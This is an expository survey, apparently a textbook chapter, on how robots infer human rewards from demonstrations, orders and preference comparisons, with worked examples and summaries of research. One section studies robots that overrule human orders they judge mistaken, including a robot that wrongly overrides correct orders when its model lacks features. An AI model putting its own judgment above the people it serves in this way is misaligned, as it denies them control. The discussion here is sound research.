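People who demonstrate a task are sometimes teaching and sometimes just performing it. A robot watching them often can't tell which, so it has to assume one or the other. Milli and Dragan asked which assumption does less harm when it is wrong, and concluded that it may be safer to assume people are just performing the task.

### Two ways to misread a walk on the pavement

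In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot has to learn whether it may cross the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. Their pedagogic human always walks on the grass when it is allowed. Suppose instead that the teaching is less strict, as after a single round of reasoning, and a pedagogic human still takes the pavement a quarter of the time when grass is allowed, compared with half the time for a literal human. Starting from even odds, a literal robot then gives a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed, and a pragmatic robot gives 1/5. If the person was only walking to work, the pragmatic robot becomes too sure that grass is forbidden. The literal robot is not sure enough if the personchose the pavement as a lesson.

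These errors matter only if they change what the robot does. Suppose the robot gains 3 by crossing when grass is allowed, loses 1 by crossing when it is forbidden, and gets 0 on the pavement. Crossing is then worthwhile if the robot's belief that grass is allowed is above 1/4. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot crosses and the pragmatic robot does not. Both cross after seeing someone on the grass. Their average payoffs are:

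| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedagogic human | 1.00 | 1.125 |
| Literal human | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The literal robot crosses the grass whatever it sees the person do, so it gains 3 half the time and loses 1 the other half. The pragmatic robot never crosses forbidden grass, but it misses the shortcut whenever grass is allowed and the person takes the pavement. When grass is allowed, a literal human takes the pavement twice as often as a pedagogic one.

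### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs always come in this order. Let U(H, R) be the expected payoff of a human and a robot who share the same payoff. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ for the pedagogic human and R₁ for the pragmatic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality takes one line:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with H₁.
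2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with H₀.

The proof assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects. Its assumption about the human is much weaker: the human must do no worse by teaching the literal robot than by ignoring it. In the grass example, teaching the literal robot gains nothing, so the middle inequality is an equality. The payoff can be the reward the robot earns or the accuracy of its inference.

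The ranking isn't enough to choose one robot for a given group of users, because its two mismatched pairs differ in both the person and the robot. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot earns 0.125 more than the literal one with each user who teaches and 0.25 less with each user who doesn't. If a share p of users teach, the pragmatic robot is the better choice when 0.125p > 0.25(1 − p), or when more than two-thirds of users teach. The theorem guarantees that the pragmatic robot does no worse than the literal one with teachers and no better with literal humans, but not which difference is larger. It does guarantee that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's, because the worst case for both is a literal human.

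### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-square demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*. One group of demonstrators had only played the game, while the other knew that a partner would learn from their moves. Each robot started by treating the eight possible reward functions as equally likely, updated after every move, and then chose the most probable one. The literal robot modelled the demonstrator as noisily rational. The pragmatic robot's model also had the demonstrator value making a literal robot's beliefs more accurate, with parameters that Ho and colleagues had chosen to match these same demonstrations.

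As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with the performing group than the literal robot was with the showing group. But when both robots watched the showing group, the literal robot did slightly better, though not significantly so. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one. The first line of the proof therefore did not hold for the people in the experiment, because R₁ is the best response to the model's teachers and these people behaved differently.

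If this held generally, the literal robot would be at least as good with everyone, so designers would face no trade-off. But the evidence comes from one task with few colours, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two robots are equally good.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the showing group were not really teaching, so they checked whether the teaching model or the performing model fitted each person better. The performing model was the better fit for 89.7% of the performers, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. They then simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest performed. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to about 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed.

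This drop is too small to explain why the literal robot did better, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten it. In a second simulation, each person could switch between the two models from move to move. The pragmatic robot was 97% accurate when everyone used the teaching model for half their moves, which was the mixture that best fitted the group as a whole. It was again 90% accurate when each simulated person used the mixture that best fitted one real person. So people must also have departed from the models in ways that neither simulation captured. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown departures the more compelling reason to prefer a literal robot.

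Even a mixture of 1% of one model and 99% of the other predicted the showing group's moves far better than either model alone, presumably because people made some moves to which each model alone gives almost no probability. If a move has a probability of one in a million under the teaching model and 0.3 under the performing model, a 1% share of the performing model raises its probability to about 0.003. Without that share, a robot could rule out the true reward function because of a single odd move. Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic robot the mixture as its model of people, which should help if such moves explain its mistakes, but the robot did no better.

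### Better predictions, worse inferences

The repair may have failed because predicting behaviour and inferring rewards are different tasks. A model of the human gives the probability of an action when the reward is known, but the robot sees the action and has to infer the reward. Milli and Dragan showed with a small example that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring rewards.

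A robot considers two reward parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, equally likely. It has nine past observations of people whose θ is known, each of whom took one of three actions. Two models try to account for them:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times seen under θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability under θ₁, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Times seen under θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability under θ₂, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
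| Probability under θ₂, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's prediction score is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the nine actions. The first model scores (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033 and the second scores (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008, so the first model's score is four times as high.

Each model's inference score is the product of the probabilities that the robot would give to the true θ after seeing each action. Only θ₁ produces x₁ and only θ₂ produces x₃, so both models give the true θ probability 1 in those six cases, and the scores depend only on the three x₂ cases. Under the first model x₂ is uninformative, so the score is (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125. Under the second, the robot gives θ₂ probability 2/3 after seeing x₂. θ₂ was the true value in two of the three cases, so the score is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and make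 the first model score higher.) The first model's better predictions come from x₃, which leaves no doubt about θ under either model.

In this example, the second model scores higher only because its error happens to compensate for the robot's wrong prior, which limits what the example can explain. Six of the nine people had θ₂, but the robot's prior treats the two parameters as equally likely. If the robot started from the true proportions, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128. The coloured-square data have no such mismatch, since everyone demonstrated all eight reward functions.

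If both models are imperfect, the one that predicts behaviour better can still lead to worse inferences, even when the prior is correct. For example, a model might predict well which side of the pavement people walk on but misjudge how often they use the grass. It could have the better predictive score overall and still lead the robot to the wrong conclusion about the only thing the robot needs to know. A designer could fit the model to the inferences directly, but this is harder because each evaluation requires a sum over all the possible reward functions.

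### When every example is a lesson

Research on programming by example favours the pragmatic learner. A person gives a computer examples of what a program should do, and the computer guesses the program. A literal learner picks at random among the programs that fit the examples. A pragmatic learner also considers which program a helpful person would have chosen those examples to convey.

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Pu, Ellis and colleagues asked 48 people to place a few symbols on a grid so that each kind of learner would reproduce a pattern. The learner showed its current guess after every symbol. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern with the pragmatic learner, and 77% found it easier to work with. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman had 30 people teach text-search patterns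 by giving strings that should match. People succeeded 95% of the time with the pragmatic learner and 51% with the literal one. With the literal learner, they had to make up the difference by adding strings that should not match, which they found mentally demanding.

Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, replayed the examples from both experiments to both kinds of learner. This is close to the crossed comparison that Milli and Dragan made with demonstrations.

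| Task, and the learner people were teaching | Literal learner succeeds | Pragmatic learner succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid patterns, literal | 64% | 75% |
| Grid patterns, pragmatic | 15% | 92% |
| Text patterns, literal | 28% | 88% |
| Text patterns, pragmatic | 13% | 82% |

The pragmatic learner did better even with examples that people had composed for a literal one. (The rows for people teaching a pragmatic learner exaggerate its lead, because those people stopped as soon as it had guessed correctly, which left few examples for the literal learner.)

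The contrast with the coloured squares has at least two likely causes. A path across a grid can be a lesson or just a way to the goal, but people give a computer examples only to inform it, so a pragmatic learner cannot mistake a casual act for a lesson. The literal learner is also a weak competitor here, since it has no preference among the programs that fit. When Pu, Ellis and colleagues gave a learner a simple preference for patterns with few symbols, it needed 3.8 examples from a simulated teacher, compared with 3.3 for the pragmatic learner. Much of the pragmatic learner's advantage may therefore come from having any sensible preference among programs.

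*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) uses "pragmatic" for a learner that does not assume anyone is teaching it, so its results do not test the ranking, even though they seem to contradict it. The agents are simulated robot arms trained to stack blocks. In training, the pragmatic learner earns a bonus when it can recognise its own goals from its own movements, which makes it better at recognising other agents' goals too. With 100 demonstrations per goal from a teacher who was not trying to inform, it inferred 61% of the goals correctly, compared with 31% for a literal learner.

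### Control over the outcome

In 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied to the case for literal robots. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives people more control over the outcome.

In the block-building task, a literal robot that initially gives the wide shape a probability below 1/3 builds the tall one whatever the human does. The pragmatic robot is responsive because it doesn't cancel the human's move. It puts its block at the side wherever the human puts theirs, so the human's block decides the shape.

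Their paper does not test a pragmatic robot with a literal human, but its reward tables are enough to calculate the result for perfectly rational players:

| Initial belief in the wide shape | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Share of teachers needed to favour the pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 78% |
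| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 14% |

The ranking holds in every row, so the reply does not refute the theorem, but it shows that the choice of robot depends heavily on the situation. If the robot is fairly sure of the wrong goal, pragmatic reading is better only when most users teach, whereas one teaching user in seven is enough if the robot is only mildly mistaken.

The reply is strongest for people who use a robot repeatedly. Someone who wanted the tall shape but got the wide one after casually starting at the side can start on top next time. Practice can't help a person get the wide shape from the literal robot, because no move will produce it. People do seem to adapt. In the 2020 experiment with grid patterns, people needed about 0.14 fewer symbols with each new pattern for the pragmatic learner and about 0.04 fewer for the literal one, although the difference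 between these rates narrowly missed significance.

The reply is weaker for people who don't know what their actions convey. A literal human who wants the tall shape gets the wrong one half the time, and the robot is certain it has understood. This person had control over the outcome but did not know it. If the task happens only once, or a mistake is hard to undo, learning from the mistake comes too late. Milli and Dragan ask what will happen given how people behave, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask what people could achieve if they knew how the robot interprets them. A designer needs both answers, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had no human participants, so their paper doesn't show how quickly people would learn.

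### A robot that is unsure

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review written for engineers, suggests that machines could infer whether a partner means to inform them, so a robot need not assume in advance that it is or isn't being taught.

Suppose the robot in the grass example thinks that half of all people teach. When grass is allowed, it expects to see someone on the pavement 37.5% of the time, the average of 25% and 50%. After seeing someone there, it believes that grass is allowed with probability 0.375/1.375 ≈ 27%, which is just above 1/4, so it crosses. If it thought that more than two-thirds of people teach, it would stay on the pavement. A robot that knows the right share therefore does as well as the better of the two fixed robots. But the robot learns little about the particular person, since seeing them on the pavement lowers its belief that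 they are teaching only from 50% to 45%. The attempt to repair the pragmatic robot with a mixture also shows that dividing belief between two wrong models may not help.

The closest test with people used language. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) modelled a guide who advises someone picking mushrooms. A guide who thinks only of the current patch tends to name a mushroom to pick, while one who also thinks ahead to patches the listener will visit later tends to describe a feature, such as green mushrooms being good. In simulations, a listener who wrongly assumed that the guide was thinking far ahead generalised too much and did worse than a literal listener. A listener who inferred both the rewards and how far ahead the guide was thinking avoided this risk but drew more cautious conclusions.

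*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) tested these listeners on 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people, scoring each listener by the average reward it would earn in later patches. The literal listener scored 0.79. Two listeners with fixed assumptions about how far ahead the guide was looking scored 0.83 and 0.91, and the one that inferred this scored 0.94. It did slightly better than a listener that was given the number of patches each tourist would visit (0.93), because people did not adjust their advice exactly as the theory predicts.

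Here even the listeners with fixed assumptions beat the literal one. But everyone in the experiment was trying to help, so the listener only had to work out how widely the advice applied. The form of the advice was also a strong hint. Demonstrations provide weaker hints. In the coloured-square game, for example, people who were teaching often returned to squares they had already visited. A robot could treat such detours as a sign of teaching. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues list detecting teaching as a next step for their learners.

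The robot could also ask whether the person is teaching. In the grass example, knowing this raises the expected payoff by at most 0.08, whereas knowing whether grass is allowed raises it by at least 0.375. If both questions take the same time, the robot should ask about the grass. Asking about teaching is more worthwhile if one answer covers a long session. But people in the showing group would presumably have said they were teaching, and the performing model still fitted 30% of them better.

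Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and think that simpler robots might be better for this reason. The experiment with grid patterns supports making robots easier to teach, but not the guess that simpler ones would be easier. Most people found the pragmatic learner easier to teach, and one complained that the literal one "needed to have things spelled out more". People taught the pragmatic learner about as efficiently as an ideal simulated teacher, but fell well short of an ideal teacher with the literal learner. Pu, Ellis and colleagues infer that people naturally expect a listener to be pragmatic.

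Both learners in that experiment displayed their current guess after every symbol, so when a learner misread the person, the person usually just had to place another symbol. The robots that Milli and Dragan tested watched a complete demonstration and then made one final guess, which nobody could correct. If a robot displayed "grass: not allowed" after watching a casual walker stay on the pavement, the walker could correct the robot before it took the long way round.

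## When the human makes random mistakes or is still learning

A person can want a robot to learn and still give it misleading evidence. Someone who likes coffee may reach for the wrong tin and make tea. They may use up the beans today without thinking of tomorrow. Or they may try tea for the first time to find out whether they like it.

Slips, limited planning, and not yet knowing one's own reward produce different patterns of mistakes. Slips on different days are unrelated, so they average out as the robot sees more demonstrations. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead makes mistakes whenever the situation requires a longer plan. Someone who is still learning what they like tends to make fewer mistakes over time, and their mistakes depend on what they have already tried.

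The noisily rational model describes slips. With a well-chosen β, it can also roughly approximate other errors. But it treats every option as separate and every choice as independent of earlier ones, and people's behaviour fits neither assumption well.

### Similar options and lasting habits

Suppose one path leads left around an obstacle and an equally good one leads right. The formula gives each a probability of 50%. If we add two more paths on the right that are almost identical to the one already there, each of the four gets 25%, so the predicted chance of going left drops by half.

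Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, recruited 80 people to test this prediction. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. With three on the right, 41% of another group went left, whereas the formula predicted 23%. Their alternative model, LESS, gives a path less weight when there are more paths similar to it. It treats the three right-hand paths as one option, so its prediction stays at 47.5%. The second group had only 37 people, so the result is compatible with LESS but also with a modest effect of the extra paths.

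A robot that learns with the plain formula can mistake the effect of the paths' layout for a preference. Suppose three of the four paths are on the right, and an indifferent person goes left half the time. With β = 2, the formula fits this behaviour only if the left path is worth (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.55 more than each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues modelled whole paths so that the number of forks would not matter, but the number of similar paths still does.

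The formula also doesn't account for habits. Suppose a person can walk to work by a short route worth 1 or a long route worth 0. With β = 2, the formula gives the long route a probability of 12%. If the person takes it four days in a row out of habit, a robot that knows these values still predicts 12% for the fifth day. A robot that doesn't know them would conclude that the person likes the long route.

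Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the noise to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Suppose there are only two policies, one that takes the long route 90% of the time (J = 0.1) and one that takes it 10% of the time (J = 0.9). With β = 2, the model at first gives the long route a probability of 23%. After four days on that route, the prediction rises to 90%.

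Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchen layouts, the noisily rational model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance, even though it had the correct reward. The policy model predicted them nearly as well as a model that had learned from many recorded games, and it adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes. They did not test whether the policy model also infers rewards better, but they argue that it should, because a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover the reward from behaviour.

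### An overconfident robot

In the earlier example about ordering supplies (the right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink 0, and a mixed box 0.9), the robot should buy a single drink only if it is more than 90% sure that drink is the right one.

Suppose the colleague is careless, with β = 0.5, and makes their preferred drink 62% of the time. After seeing one drink, a robot that uses the correct β raises its belief that the colleague prefers that drink to 62% and buys the mixed box. A robot that assumes β = 4 raises its belief to 98% and buys only the drink it saw, which is the wrong one 38% of the time. A robot can also make the opposite error and assume β = 0.5 when the colleague is careful, with β = 4.

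| Colleague's true β | β the robot assumes | Average regret after one drink | Average regret after five drinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Overestimating β is much worse here than underestimating it. The overconfident robot commits as soon as either drink has a majority, and a careless colleague's choices often give the wrong drink that majority. The underconfident robot waits until it has seen five more of one drink than of the other, but a careful colleague usually produces that lead right away.

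Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give a general reason for the asymmetry in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The probability of a mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. One wrong drink shifts the odds against the true reward by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.5 and 55 at β = 4. But if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes.

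Ghosal and colleagues simulated this in grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions. Before learning the unknown reward, the robot estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback on rewards it already knew. With very noisy simulated people, this robot had much less regret than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β. Estimating β also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases instead of random noise. If no good estimate is available, the researchers advise guessing a low β.

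The person's β also affects what the robot should ask for. At low β, comparisons between two paths gave the robot more information than demonstrations did, even when β was the same for both, while at higher β demonstrations were more informative. A robot that overestimates a person's skill may therefore keep requesting demonstrations when comparisons would work better.

### Teaching in spite of mistakes

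The human's teaching can make up for some of their random mistakes. In their full results, Malik and colleagues report how often each pair of simulated human and robot made the right meal in a four-recipe kitchen.

| Human | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
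| Teaches, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

Noise lowered the average success rate by 3 percentage points when the human taught and by 29 when the human did not. A robot with more accurate expectations of the human could not make up the difference. Even the robot that expected a noisy literal human succeeded only 48% of the time when paired with such a human.

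One reason for caution is that the noisily rational teacher chooses actions by values that include the robot's response, so the model assumes that mistakes that would mislead the robot are rare. But a person's hand can slip onto the wrong tin whatever the robot will conclude from it. Malik and colleagues partly addressed this in a follow-up with ten kinds of human behaviour. Some of the humans acted at random 1% or 10% of the time, however bad the mistake, and some also had a preference for waiting. Teams still did much better when the human taught.

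Teaching cannot overcome every level of noise. In the similar kitchen that Fisac and colleagues simulated, it helped little when the human's choices were very noisy (β = 1). Together, these simulations suggest that teaching makes a team robust to moderate noise in a toy cooking task.

### When short-sightedness is informative

Some imperfect behaviour reveals more about a person's reward than perfect behaviour would, if the robot knows what kind of imperfection to expect. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two cars, whatever their reward. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead usually did the same, but those who cared enough about speed swung off the road to overtake.

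The robot had to work out which of four reward functions was the true one, so a random guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. The middle column below shows the probability that the robot typically assigned to the true reward function, converted from the researchers' measure of accuracy. The last column comes from a different learning algorithm and shows how well a car would drive using the estimated reward function.

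| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability of the true reward | Normalised reward from driving on the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.86 |

The robot learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because that driver's behaviour barely depended on the reward.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and 64 possible rewards. They tried eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths. For seven of them, including optimism, random noise and short-sightedness, at least one strength led to better inferences than perfect planning. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. They also proved that in some problems a perfect planner's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a noisily rational one identifies it completely. The proof works because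 the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is, as in the earlier example of strong and mild coffee drinkers.

This helps the robot learn but doesn't help the person, who leaves the road in the driving example. It also depends on the robot having the right model of the person. Suppose someone looks only four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the simulations, this assumption could make the robot's estimates worse than its initial guess. The robot often did better when it knew the kind of irrationality, even if it assumed the wrong strength.

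These results look less favourable to the noisily rational model than those of Ghosal and colleagues. One likely reason is that Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, while Ghosal and colleagues fitted it to each simulated person. A fitted β can fall when behaviour is hard to explain, which makes the robot less confident in any wrong conclusions it draws. Both studies used simulated biases, whereas real people have mixtures of biases that no one has fully described.

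### People who do not yet know what they like

A learner's early choices reflect what they have tried as much as what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies this with a game of four options, each with its own fixed probability of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. At the start, neither the human nor the robot knows which option is best. In each of 50 rounds, the human requests an option, the robot chooses which one to use, and the human sees the reward. The robot sees only the requests.

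If the human already knew which option was best, the robot could use whichever one they had requested most often, and its total regret would stay finite however long the game lasted. If the human is still learning, the same rule can leave the robot choosing a worse option forever. For example, someone might know how much they enjoy tea but be new to coffee, and their first few coffees might happen to be bad. They then keep requesting tea and the robot keeps serving it, so neither finds out that good coffee would have been better.

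The robot can prevent this by occasionally serving every option, less often as time goes on, and otherwise serving the one requested most often. The paper proves that the share of wrong choices then falls to zero, provided the human most often requests the option with the best average payoff so far. The robot helps this person explore, although it never sees a payoff.

The researchers then trained assistants for simulated humans with different learning strategies. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance.

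| Human's strategy | Assistant expects this strategy | Assistant expects someone who knows the best option but sometimes slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Choose each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favour options that might be better than they look | +2.43 | +1.28 |
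| Near-optimal exploration | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five strategies, an assistant that treated the human's learning as random mistakes was worse than no assistant. (The small loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training, since an assistant could always avoid a loss by copying the requests.) Training an assistant for the wrong learning strategy was sometimes less harmful. For example, an assistant trained for the first strategy also helped people who used the next three.

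The strategy that gained most from assistance performs poorly on its own. It repeats a request after a payoff of 1 and switches after a payoff of 0, so it keeps abandoning even the best option. But this rule lets the robot infer the last payoff from each request, so the robot can explore as efficiently as if it saw the payoffs. With the robot's help, this strategy's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across strategies, the more the first five requests revealed about the best option, the lower the regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82). As with demonstrations, the human who performs best alone is not necessarily the best partner for a robot. However, all of these humans were simple programs, and the game has no lasting states, so it leaves out most of what makes real preferences hard to discover.

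### Following an order or correcting it

People also make mistakes when they give orders. With β = 2, someone who prefers coffee orders it 88% of the time and tea the other 12%. A robot that always obeys earns 0.88 per order on average, while one that has learned the preference can serve coffee every time and earn 1.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which a human who knows the reward parameters θ gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that if the robot's model is right, choosing the action with the highest average reward under its belief is never worse in expectation than always obeying. The two policies are the same only if the human is perfectly rational. A robot can therefore outperform the person it learns from, but only by sometimes disobeying. If the person makes more mistakes,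 the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn.

The theorem's condition is hard to meet. Suppose the coffee drinker wants tea after a bad night's sleep, but the robot's model has no feature for sleep. The robot will treat a correct order for tea as a mistake and overrule it. Milli and colleagues simulated errors in the robot's model with ten actions, ten features and β = 0.5. When the model lacked features that mattered, the robot disobeyed too often and could earn less than an obedient one. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still earned more than an obedient one. If a designer is unsure what matters to people, it is safer to include too many features than too few.

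A wrong β affects only some robots. If a robot ignores its prior and acts on the single reward that best fits the orders, changing β rescales the estimated weights but does not change the best action. Such a robot is still not cautious. In the supplies example, it would buy only coffee after seeing one coffee order, whatever β it assumed.

But this kind of robot offers a way to detect missing features. It should disobey a person's first order only if no reward in its model could make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues therefore have the robot obey for the first ten rounds and check each order as though it were the first. If too many orders could not be the best choice under any reward in the model, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they were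 not.

### Choices between chatbot answers

The noisily rational model also underlies much of the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so as to predict these choices. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, is noisily rational choice with two options:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

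where r is an answer's score and β is part of its scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

Recent data support the idea that people choose less reliably when two answers are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If their mistakes were independent, 68% agreement would mean that they picked the answer they preferred about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but this much noise is not unusual. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators working without AI tools matched earlier human labels 81% of the time on objective questions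 and 76% on subjective ones.

The formula is also inaccurate when people compare similar language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts from the models' overall scores. The researchers attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking of the models, so the formula may be good enough for a leaderboard but still misjudge how much better a new version is than the old one.

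A larger problem arises when a single reward model learns from many people, because the formula treats their disagreements as noise. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that pooling the choices of people with consistent preferences can produce a cycle. For example, three people might rank three answers, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with two-thirds of the votes, and no set of scores can reproduce these results.

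Pooling also hides how strong people's preferences are. Suppose three people slightly prefer X, two strongly prefer Y, and nobody makes mistakes. X wins 60% of the votes and gets the higher score, even if Y has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this, which *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) restates. If preferences depend on something the learner cannot see, and every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, the formula ranks options by their average chance of winning, not by their expected value.

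Researchers have tried changing the training method, the data and the people. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a training method that tolerates errors in the assumed model of how people choose. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, its answers beat those of other methods in 53–98% of comparisons. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is, much like a personal β, and keeps only the attentive users' labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trains people to choose the way the formula assumes, and finds that their choices shift towards the intended model.

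### Demonstrations of mixed quality

A collection of demonstrations may come from both experts and novices, and even experts sometimes perform badly. A robot that imitates all the demonstrations equally will learn the mistakes along with the skill, so many methods try to find the good demonstrations first. According to the survey in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), several of these methods assume that most demonstrations are good, which may be false when the teachers are novices. Another method estimates each demonstrator's expertise while it learns the task. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) uses language descriptions to filter a mixed collection.

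*AWLS* (2026) tests how well such learning tolerates noise in simulated manipulation tasks. It adds noise to expert demonstrations until their success rate falls from nearly 100% to below 20%, then mixes clean and noisy demonstrations in different proportions. Every method did worse as the share of noisy demonstrations grew, but the performance of the paper's new method, which gives more weight to better actions, fell least. The demonstrators were trained programs. Because their clean demonstrations almost always succeeded, the methods had no room to surpass them, and the experiment measures only resistance to bad examples.

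If a person ranks their demonstrations, a robot can learn to do better than the best one. Suppose someone demonstrates making coffee in four, three and two minutes and ranks the faster attempts higher. A robot that infers a reward for speed can look for a way to do it in one minute, instead of copying the two-minute attempt. The same choice formula applies, with whole demonstrations in place of answers. Bad demonstrations become useful because they show which changes make the result worse.

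The robot is then extrapolating beyond anything the person has shown it. If the faster attempts also used fewer beans, a reward for saving beans fits the ranking just as well, and a robot that pursues that reward will serve weak coffee. Comparisons between new attempts can show whether speed or saving beans explains the ranking. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) combines such comparisons with ranked good and bad demonstrations. In its experiments, the demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward or its exact opposite. The true reward also determined the rankings, whereas people will sometimes rank their own attempts in the wrong order.

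## When errors are systematic and look like preferences

Alice means to eat lunch at a vegetarian café, but the walk takes her past a doughnut shop, and on most days she eats there instead. A robot that will order her lunches has to work out what she wants. She may prefer doughnuts, or she may prefer the café and keep giving in to temptation. Temptation pulls her the same way every time, so its effect doesn't average out over many lunches as random slips would. A robot that expects only random slips therefore becomes more and more certain that she prefers doughnuts.

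A person's behaviour depends on her reward function and on how she turns it into action, and the robot can't see either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. The robot observes π and has to split it into p and R.

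### One choice, many explanations

Suppose Alice is at the shop door and can either buy a doughnut or walk on to the café. With two possible reward functions and two actions, only four planners exist:

| Planner | Action if she values the café more | Action if she values doughnuts more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Café | Doughnut |
| Anti-rational (picks what she values less) | Doughnut | Café |
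| Doughnut, whatever she values | Doughnut | Doughnut |
| Café, whatever she values | Café | Café |

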